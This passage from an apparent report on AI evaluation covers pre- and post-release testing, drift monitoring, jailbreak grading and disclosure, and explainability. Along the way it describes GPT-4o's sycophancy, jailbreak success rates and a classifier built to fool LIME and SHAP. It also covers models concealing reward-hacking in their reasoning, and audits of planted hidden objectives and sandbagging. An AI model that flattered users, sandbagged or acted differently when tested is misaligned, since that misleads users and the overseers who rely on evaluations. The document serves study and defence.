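The tested version may also differ from the one that people use. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra, and SecureBio tested several pre-release versions, some without safeguards. Testing different versions is useful if testers report which version produced each result. Anthropic measured the alignment of Claude Mythos 5 and inferred that Claude Fable 5 would be similar, since the two share the same underlying model. This inference is reasonable for the model, but not for its answers in the finished product.

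*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's classifiers screened each prompt before Fable 5 answered it, and that in Anthropic's own apps a flagged prompt went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Independent testers' benchmark scores could therefore combine answers from both models. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts for 30 days.

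Changes to a test can also change its scores. Later in September, OpenAI reran its alignment tests in slightly updated form, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of trying to get around a blocked action rose from 5% to 7.3%. OpenAI also corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after release because of an error in the test setup. Neither change would have altered the decision to release Astra, but small differences between scores in a system card are less reliable than their reported precision implies.

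Developers often start using a model internally before outside tests begin. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out protections for each stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse once the public has access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

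### Government access before release

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement but concludes that a licensing system now exists in practice.

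Two events that month support this view. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw both models. Bike4Mind's archive page, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, still lists them as suspended, but Anthropic restored access on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company did so at the government's request and had told the government who was taking part.

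OpenAI presented this as part of its continuing work with the government, and the request was not an order. But OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its two best models, so it had a strong reason to agree. Although the framework may be formally voluntary, a developer whose model worries officials would take a large commercial risk by refusing.

Early access could still improve the tests, since 30 days is ten times as long as Apollo had with Astra. OpenAI wants stronger public institutions to carry out evaluations before release. But in early November the administration was refusing to release information about its framework (The Information, 2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Until the government publishes its methods, outsiders can learn very little about a model's safety from a company's statement that officials tested it before release.

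## What does evaluation after release add?

Even a 30-day test ends before the public starts using the system. Evaluation after release examines how the system behaves with real users, real attackers and changing data. If the system performs badly, the results should lead someone to repair or withdraw it.

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the system good enough to release? | Is it working as expected, and is it still? |
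| Inputs | Cases that testers write, collect or replay | Whatever people send, including requests nobody expected |
| Adversary | Testers with a budget, a deadline and agreed rules | Anyone, with no deadline, who can share whatever works |
| Correct answers | Often known beforehand for classifiers, and left to a judge for chatbots | Often late, missing or altered by the system's own decisions |
| Action that follows | Retrain, add safeguards, limit access or delay | Repair, return to the old version, restrict or withdraw |
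| Blind spots | Rare failures, unusual users, slow effects and later changes | Harm that nobody reports, and copies running where the developer can't see them |

### Releasing in stages

A developer can limit the damage from an unknown fault by giving a new version to a few users first. Suppose a chatbot has ten million conversations a day and a fault spoils one in 10,000. A test before release could easily miss it. Releasing the new version to 1% of users would spoil about ten conversations a day, compared with 1,000 in a full release, and ten is still enough to investigate if somebody notices them.

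Volunteers make convenient early users, but they tend to be enthusiasts, so they may never run into a fault that affects beginners. Choosing users at random avoids this problem and allows an A/B test, in which one group gets the old version and another gets the new one over the same days. A holiday or a news event affects both groups equally, so a difference between them probably comes from the new version. However, the test measures only what the company decided to count, such as how often people click a thumbs-up.

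Hospitals and banks can also run a model silently. In a hospital, for example, the software scores each patient but staff don't see the scores, and researchers later compare them with what happened. The scores can't influence treatment, so they don't change the outcomes they're compared with, as they might in ordinary use. But a silent trial can't show whether busy nurses will respond to a model's alerts.

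### Reviewing live use

Reviewers can't read ten million conversations a day, so they have to sample them. They find more failures per hour by reading conversations that a filter or a complaint has flagged, but they can't tell from those alone how common failures are overall. To estimate that, they also need a random sample of the rest.

Suppose filters flag 0.5% of conversations, and reviewers find that 15% of the flagged ones contain a harmful answer. They also read 2,000 unflagged conversations and find two harmful answers, or 0.1%. The overall rate is then

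0.005 × 15% + 0.995 × 0.1% ≈ 0.17%

More than half of the harmful answers in this example are in conversations that no filter flagged. The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on two cases, but reviewers who read only flagged conversations would have missed all the harmful answers in unflagged ones.

### Measuring drift

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in the data a system receives, or in what those data mean. Lenders have long measured it with the population stability index, which compares how cases are spread across groups now with how they were spread when the developers built the model:

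PSI = Σ(a − e)·ln(a/e)

In this formula, e is the expected share of cases in a group, a is the actual share now, and the sum covers all the groups. Suppose a credit model originally put 50% of applicants in the low-risk band, 30% in the middle band and 20% in the high-risk band, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%.

| Band | e | a | (a − e)·ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.022 |
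| Medium risk | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| High risk | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.041 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.063 |

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one, so 0.06 wouldn't normally trigger an investigation. But the rule doesn't adjust for sample size. If the lender compared 100 old applicants with 100 new ones using three bands, chance alone would produce a value of about 0.04 on average. With 10,000 in each group, chance would produce about 0.0004, so 0.06 would be a real but modest change.

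The index can stay small even when the model has become inaccurate, because the formula doesn't include outcomes. Suppose 2% of low-risk applicants, 5% of medium-risk ones and 10% of high-risk ones used to default. If a recession doubles all three rates but the mix of applicants stays at 50/30/20, the overall default rate rises from 4.5% to 9%. The index is zero, yet the model now predicts only half the defaults that occur. If instead the mix moves to 40/30/30 and the three rates stay the same, the index rises to 0.06 even though the model's predictions are still correct.

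The index is still useful as an early warning because a lender can calculate it on the day people apply but may wait years to learn who defaults. To find out whether accuracy has dropped, the lender needs recent cases with known outcomes. The hospital and camera comparisons described earlier can suggest which changes to look for, but they can't show which have occurred.

### Testing again and collecting reports

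Developers also need to repeat the red-teaming when they change the system, and outsiders now do some of this without being asked. Gray Swan tests new releases and had published reports on 78 models by November 2026. It keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, even by accident. In its tests, individual attack attempts got past the chemical-weapons safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

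Results from outside evaluators are easier to act on when they come with a remedy. FAR.AI launched its leaderboard with a minimum standard for safeguards. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, at least one leading developer already uses each defence in the standard in its products, so a company that does badly would have trouble arguing that the fixes are impractical.

Bounties can keep people looking for flaws after official testing ends, but only if they stay open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, object to bounties that run for a month or two and cover one narrow attack on one product. They want programmes that run all year and cover many kinds of harm.

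Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six new safety incidents and began introducing an internal process for reporting such problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). But incident counts are hard to interpret. A rise may mean that the system has become worse, that more people are using it, or that staff have become more willing to report problems. If a company has no reported incidents, it may lack a good way to report them.

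### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, built a model to alert staff to patients likely to develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before independent researchers had published much about how well it worked.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

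At the alert level studied, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, and the patient had sepsis in only 843 of them. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model also missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time, the cases where an alarm is most useful.

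Epic replied that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. A different alert level could have reduced missed cases but increased false alarms, or the reverse. But the AUC doesn't depend on the alert level, so changing that level couldn't have raised it above 0.63, though refitting the model to each hospital's patients might have.

The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020 because the change in patients during the COVID-19 pandemic was causing so many spurious ones, as Finlayson and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. In a separate study of 24 hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that daily alerts rose by 43% around the start of the pandemic even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. A drift monitor would have detected this jump. It would probably have missed the model's original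 weakness, because a model that has always been inaccurate can produce the same spread of scores every month.

Epic overhauled its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Ross (2022), in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, reported that the company had adopted a more standard definition of sepsis and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients. The old version had relied partly on what doctors were already doing, such as ordering antibiotics, so it could appear to predict sepsis when it was detecting that a doctor suspected it.

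In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much a sepsis model's performance depended on scores from after clinicians had recognised the illness. The original model's AUC was 0.62 with some of those scores included and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, without them. Anyone validating a medical alarm should therefore check when each correct warning came as well as how many there were.

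The model was useful in at least one setting. In a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) sent its alerts to doctors and pharmacists for one group of patients. That group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the other group. Alerts may be more useful in an emergency department, where patients haven't yet been diagnosed, and involving pharmacists may have made them harder to ignore. The trial tested the alerts and the pharmacists' involvement together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model.

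### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This was risky for users already in distress.

OpenAI had already made several major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o and had a routine for testing them. Willison (2025) had criticised OpenAI's first explanation of the failure as thin, but he welcomed this later one because it described the routine in detail. The table combines OpenAI's account with *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI.

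| Check before release | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Good results, but none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy |
| Hands-on trials by expert testers | Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", though their instructions concerned tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy |
| Safety tests | No reason to stop, but they concentrated on direct harm by malicious users |
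| A/B tests with a small group of users | The people who tried the update seemed to like it |

OpenAI gave users' approval in an A/B test more weight than its testers' unease, which was understandable because the test produced numbers and the testers had only a feeling. But people often enjoy flattery, so their approval couldn't show whether the model was better or just more flattering. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which OpenAI thinks weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The test and the training therefore shared a weakness, their reliance on user approval, and a test with ten times as many people would have given the same wrong answer with more statistical confidence.

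Complaints began soon after the release. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions as a quick remedy, and on 28 April, three days after the release, it started restoring the previous version. It could act this fast because ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls.

The company said it would add sycophancy to its release tests, give more weight to testers' impressions, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release even when the A/B results look good. Every later model could then be routinely tested for a failure that only the public had noticed. The episode also suggests that when an expert says something is wrong but can't say what, other companies should have someone spend a day finding out before the release goes ahead.

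### Missing outcomes and lost copies

In both cases somebody eventually learned what had gone wrong, but often nobody does. A chatbot's developer rarely learns whether a user followed its medical advice, and people who are unhappy with an answer may just leave.

A system can also change the outcomes people use to judge it. Suppose an alarm correctly identifies 100 patients who would develop sepsis without treatment, and doctors prevent 40 of the cases. The hospital's records then show 60 correct alarms and 40 that look false. A model retrained on those records may learn to rate patients like those 40 as low risk. Hiding some alarms at random would give a clean comparison, but it is hard to justify once doctors believe the alarms save lives. A silent trial before launch, in which the system records its alarms but doctors don't see them, avoids that problem.

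Privacy limits what monitors can see. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes, and a reviewer who reads those conversations intrudes on their privacy even when looking for a real danger. A partial remedy is to have a model summarise conversations and show staff only patterns that many users share. This protects individuals fairly well but hides rare cases, including some of the most serious.

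A company has the least control over a model whose weights it has published, because it can't recall the copies or see how people use them. *Security Stress Test* found that attackers with little skill broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. Monitoring after release can warn people about such weaknesses and inform decisions about the next model, but it can't replace testing before the weights are published.

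Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected many such obstacles for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, by Rao, Keller and colleagues, draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025, which brought together about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It divides monitoring into six kinds:

| Kind of monitoring | What it checks |
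|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operational | Whether the service stays up and consistent |
| Human factors | Whether people get clear, high-quality results |
| Security | Whether the system resists attack and misuse |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and standards |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether its wider effects are good for people |

A larger share of the workshop comments concerned how people interact with AI, while more of the literature dealt with security. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be under-researched. The GPT-4o case is consistent with this, since its users were not attacking anything.

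Participants also complained that nobody had agreed on what to measure or what to do when a monitor finds something odd. A developer may also not know how its customers use a model, and those customers can't see how the model works. Sharing activity logs would help both, but the logs may contain personal data that the companies can't legally pass on without consent. Some employees use chatbots through personal accounts, which their employer can't monitor.

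The publication records what practitioners find difficult and doesn't test any monitoring method. It is good evidence that the field lacks standards, but a company can't prove its monitoring works by saying it follows the six categories.

### Duties to monitor and report

European law will require some of this work. Under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data about the system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted.

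Because the high-risk rules have been postponed, these duties will not take practical effect until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The two articles depend on each other. The time limit for reporting starts only when a provider becomes aware of an incident, so without Article 72 a company could delay reporting by not looking for incidents.

Article 55 already requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The European Commission's code of practice adds deadlines for a first report, from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Under the code, developers should also give independent researchers access to their models after release and should not sue those who follow the agreed rules.

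Medical regulators have more experience with products that change after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, usually within 30 days. For AI-enabled devices, it also accepts a "predetermined change control plan", in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result would be acceptable. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024.

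This kind of plan would suit many other AI products, because it settles the tests before anyone has a new version to defend. But it can't cover unpredicted changes in the patients. In September 2025, the FDA was still asking the public how best to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including how to detect drift. Many prediction tools also reach hospitals without going through the agency, and Epic's original sepsis model was one of them.

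### Grading a jailbreak

A report is useful only if its recipients can tell how serious the problem is. Anthropic and the US government had no agreed scale for comparing jailbreaks when the government forced the company to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the trigger was an alleged jailbreak that covered only a narrow range of cyber tasks.

After restoring access, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders add up scores for four things:

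- how much the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks or targets it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find out about it

If an attacker gains nothing beyond existing tools, the grading stops at CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which graders may raise, for example if no quick fix exists.

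Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today, since every scanner detects the flaw. A company should therefore date each grade and grade old findings again when circumstances change.

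The fourth score, discoverability, is zero for a jailbreak that took months to find and that a trusted researcher keeps secret, while a public one gets full marks. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its grade even if the jailbreak itself hasn't changed. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but using the total to set the researcher's pay would be unfair, because the hardest discoveries would lose points.

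In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system of its own. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale that security teams use for ordinary software flaws. The Forum's system grades how much capability a jailbreak adds, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy. These criteria closely resemble the first three parts of Anthropic's draft. An industry-wide scale would let a government compare reports about different companies' models. But if each company still grades the attacks on its own products, it will still be tempted to choose the lower number.

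### Reporting a jailbreak safely

Someone who finds a dangerous jailbreak may have no way to report it to the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded them from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step help with a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

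The two existing bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to discuss jailbreaks without its consent, even ones it has fixed. A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and the agreements don't make clear whether a researcher may warn the other companies. Researchers who refuse to sign can stay silent or post the method online, where criminals can read it.

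Secrecy is useful because a published attack method is dangerous until companies have fixed the weakness it exploits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but they object to secrecy with no end date. They propose letting researchers warn governments and other affected developers immediately, and describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place or a set period has passed.

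Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 already works much like this. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for findings, and it doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened it because of government pressure, since the company kept stricter terms for risks at least as severe.

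They would eventually hand the job to an independent clearinghouse, which would receive reports, grade them by one standard, tell every affected company at once, and publish how long each took to respond. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done something similar for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, though companies can still ignore the reports.

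Google argues that such programmes are the wrong remedy because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so he stands to benefit from a larger role for outside testers, but he also has first-hand experience of how companies respond. Even if fixes take as long as Google says, a company can acknowledge a report and warn others in the meantime.

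The comparison with software is weakest for models whose weights have been published. A disclosure deadline normally gives a company time to release a patch before attackers learn the details. When people run their own copies of a model, a patch won't reach those who want to misuse it, so publishing the method after 90 days would be as dangerous as publishing it immediately. For these models, a clearinghouse could tell governments and the developer what the jailbreak makes possible but keep the method confidential for much longer.

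## Can explanations of a model's decisions count as evidence of sound validation?

A hospital choosing software to read chest X-rays may see a demonstration in which each diagnosis comes with a coloured map of the image, brightest over the lungs. The map suggests that the software relies on the same areas a radiologist would, and the vendor may offer it as a sign that the system is sound. Methods that aim to show why a model gave an output are called explainability methods.

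The map could support three claims: that the software based its diagnosis on the bright areas, that maps help doctors notice the software's mistakes, and that a company able to produce them has validated its product well. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an accurate map may not help a busy doctor, and a company can add maps to software that nobody has tested in a hospital.

### How the methods work

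The simplest approach is to use a model that people can read. A lender's scorecard, for example, might add points for a steady income and subtract them for missed payments. The explanation is the model, so the two can't differ. Anyone reading the card would see if listing "home improvement" as a loan's purpose earned extra points.

Larger models need a separate explanation, such as a saliency map, which colours each pixel by how much it matters to the answer. The basic version calculates this from the gradient, which attacks on image classifiers also use.

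LIME explains one decision at a time. It makes many altered copies of a case, records the model's answer to each, and fits a simple weighted sum g to those answers. It looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(x′)·[f(x′) − g(x′)]² + complexity of g

Here f is the model, x′ is an altered copy, and π(x′) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original case. The weights in g are the explanation.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. A popular tool called SHAP treats a model's inputs as the players. Suppose a loan model gives an applicant 0 points with no information, 10 with only their income, 20 with only their repayment history, and 50 with both. The method adds the two features in every possible order and averages the points each contributes.

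| Order | Income adds | History adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 10 | 40 |
| History first | 30 | 20 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 20 | 30 |

The shares always add up to the total, which is 50 here. But 20 of those points appear only when the model has both features, and the method splits them equally, so you can't tell from the shares alone that the features work together. Ten features can be added in more than 3.6 million orders, so the software usually estimates the average. It "removes" a feature by filling in values from other applicants, which can produce combinations that no real person could have.

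Researchers can also study a network's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property from these activations, such as whether a language model is being deceptive. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into many features, which people then try to label.

Finally, many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This is the easiest kind of explanation to read, and evaluators already rely on it. Apollo, for example, counted how often GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned a test. However, a model generates this text much as it generates any other, so it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

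### Whether an explanation matches the model

One way to test a saliency method is to destroy what the network has learned and see whether the map changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) did this by replacing networks' weights with random numbers, one layer after another. Maps based on plain gradients changed, as they should, but those from a variant called Guided BackProp barely did, even when the whole network was random. The Guided BackProp maps looked convincing because they still outlined the bird in the photograph, but a simple edge detector produces similar pictures without using a model.

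*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued in response that the result depends on the task. It repeated the test with constructed images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided BackProp passed. The method may therefore be better than the original experiment implied. A vendor can settle this for its own product by running the test on its own model and images.

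A SHAP explanation may not show how changing an input would change the model's answer. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods like SHAP, which give each input a share of the difference between the model's answer for this case and its average answer. The shares must add up to that difference. If a model uses only income, and an applicant scores 60 when the average is 50, income's share has to be +10. It would be +10 whether a small pay rise raised the applicant's score or lowered it, so the applicant can't use it to work out what to change.

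The paper's theorem extends this to models with many features. For methods that satisfy the adding-up rule and one other common condition, any test that uses only the shares to decide how a model behaves near a given case obeys

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is how reliably the test detects a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is how reliably the test rules the behaviour out when it is absent. No such test can guarantee better results than random guessing.

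The theorem concerns the worst case among all the models that a flexible network could represent, but experiments on eight datasets found that explanations were mostly unreliable for trained networks too. SHAP and a related method, Integrated Gradients, were close to random guessing at determining whether raising a feature would raise the score, and whether the model was sensitive to the feature at all. Simpler gradient methods sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method beat guessing by much on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly, by changing the feature many times and recording the outputs.

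Rankings of features can also be unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For instance, salary and rent carry much of the same information, so of two equally accurate credit models, one may rely more on salary and the other on rent. If retraining shifts a lender's model from one to the other, a faithful ranking will change even if the model's decisions hardly do.

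A dishonest developer can go further and choose the explanation. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) took records of 6,172 defendants from Florida and built a classifier that labelled each defendant high-risk or low-risk purely by race. They added a second model to detect the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP create. The system applied a harmless rule based on an irrelevant feature to those cases and used the racist rule only on real defendants.

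LIME then ranked the irrelevant feature as most important for every defendant in the test set, although race still decided every real case. The disguise worked less well against SHAP, removing race from first place for 84% of defendants. It also changed some real decisions, so the system followed the original rule only 91% of the time. Simply comparing the labels that black and white defendants received would have exposed the system. The trick depends on the model's ability to distinguish a test from real use, which also makes evaluation awareness a problem in language models.

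### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, once without help and once with a hint, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

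*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, which influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of those cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training methods and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency least often, in 35.5% of cases.

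These rates depend heavily on the classification method. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates also depend on the text examined. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the information, though a short final answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer sees far fewer acknowledgements than a developer who can also read the reasoning.

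The gaps may be largest where a developer most needs the information. When Chen and colleagues trained models in a way that led them to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Other researchers, including Baker and colleagues, argue that reasoning can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't perfectly reflect the model's calculations. If a model writes down a plan to delete files, its monitor has good reason to step in, but innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

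Activations sometimes contain information that the written reasoning lacks. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to predict whether a model would use a planted hint. Before the model wrote anything, the probes did as well as a language model that read all of its reasoning, and they did better once the reasoning was complete. However, the researchers knew which hints they had planted, so they could target the probes at something specific.

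### Whether explanations help people find faults

Knowing what to look for matters for people too. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on shortcuts. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of one age group, so a classifier could identify that group from the tag. They then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew about the possible shortcuts.

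The table gives the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a shortcut.

| Explanation | Participants not warned | Participants warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Only participants who were warned and had TCAV rejected the faulty model. TCAV measures how much a model relies on a concept that the user names, so it works best when the user already suspects the right concept. Explanations made unwarned participants more hesitant. With saliency maps or TCAV, they rated a sound model 4 and the faulty one 3. This suggests that the explanations helped slightly, but not enough to keep the faulty model out of use.

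The maps also falsely highlighted the tag in models that did not use it, and every method performed poorly when the shortcut was a blurred background. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts. But it scores the explanations themselves, and a person looking at the map may miss a difference that a statistical measure detects.

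Doctors have a similar difficulty. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. Each clinician diagnosed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, some without AI, some with a reasonably accurate model and some with a deliberately biased one. About half also saw a heat map of the area that had influenced the model.

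| Help given | Diagnostic accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one biased model that tended to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Heat maps explaining its decisions highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density, but clinicians still followed the model. Biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points, and the heat maps recovered about two of those points, a difference that could be due to chance. The study can't rule out a benefit of up to seven points, but even that would have left clinicians less accurate than with no AI.

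Explanations may not add much to good models either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. An AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a saliency map raised it only to 88.5%, not a statistically significant improvement.

Specialists who set out to investigate a model can do much better. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined how models learned to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In one training set, the positive X-rays came from scientific papers and websites, while the negative ones came from a single American hospital, so a model could do well by recognising where an X-ray came from. When the researchers tested their models on X-rays from elsewhere, the models lost half their predictive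 performance.

Saliency maps highlighted arrows, the edges of the images, and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The researchers trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive, and it often changed the same letters. To test whether the letters affected the model's output, they swapped them between positive and negative X-rays. The model's estimate of COVID-19 moved in the expected direction, by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

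The external test had shown that something was wrong, and the explanations helped identify it. They could also reveal shortcuts that an external test would miss. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in how patients were positioned carried over to the second set of hospitals, so a model could use them and still score well there. But someone had to know which marks were medically irrelevant. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians* mentions an intensive-care model whose explanations require similar knowledge to interpret. The model treated a priest's visit as a strong sign that a patient would soon die. The pattern is real, but relying on it would lead to wrong predictions in a hospital where priests visit everyone.

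### Audits for planted faults

To measure whether explanation tools help auditors, researchers can plant a fault in a model and ask teams to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high marks from the automated scoring system used in training, even where that system was wrong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

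This is good evidence that deep access helps, but weaker evidence for explanations, because the successful teams could search the training data as well as the model's internals. The game also included no model without a problem, so a team that always assumed there was one would have been right every time.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the task harder by adding harmless models. One team trained two models to sandbag, which means to hide an ability during a test, and gave three harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to tell the sandbagging models from the harmless ones.

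| Audit | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, three teams | Weights and training data | All three found it |
| Hidden objective, one team | Conversation only | Did not find it |
| Sandbagging, first phase (160 person-hours) | Conversation and probes on activations, but no further training | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
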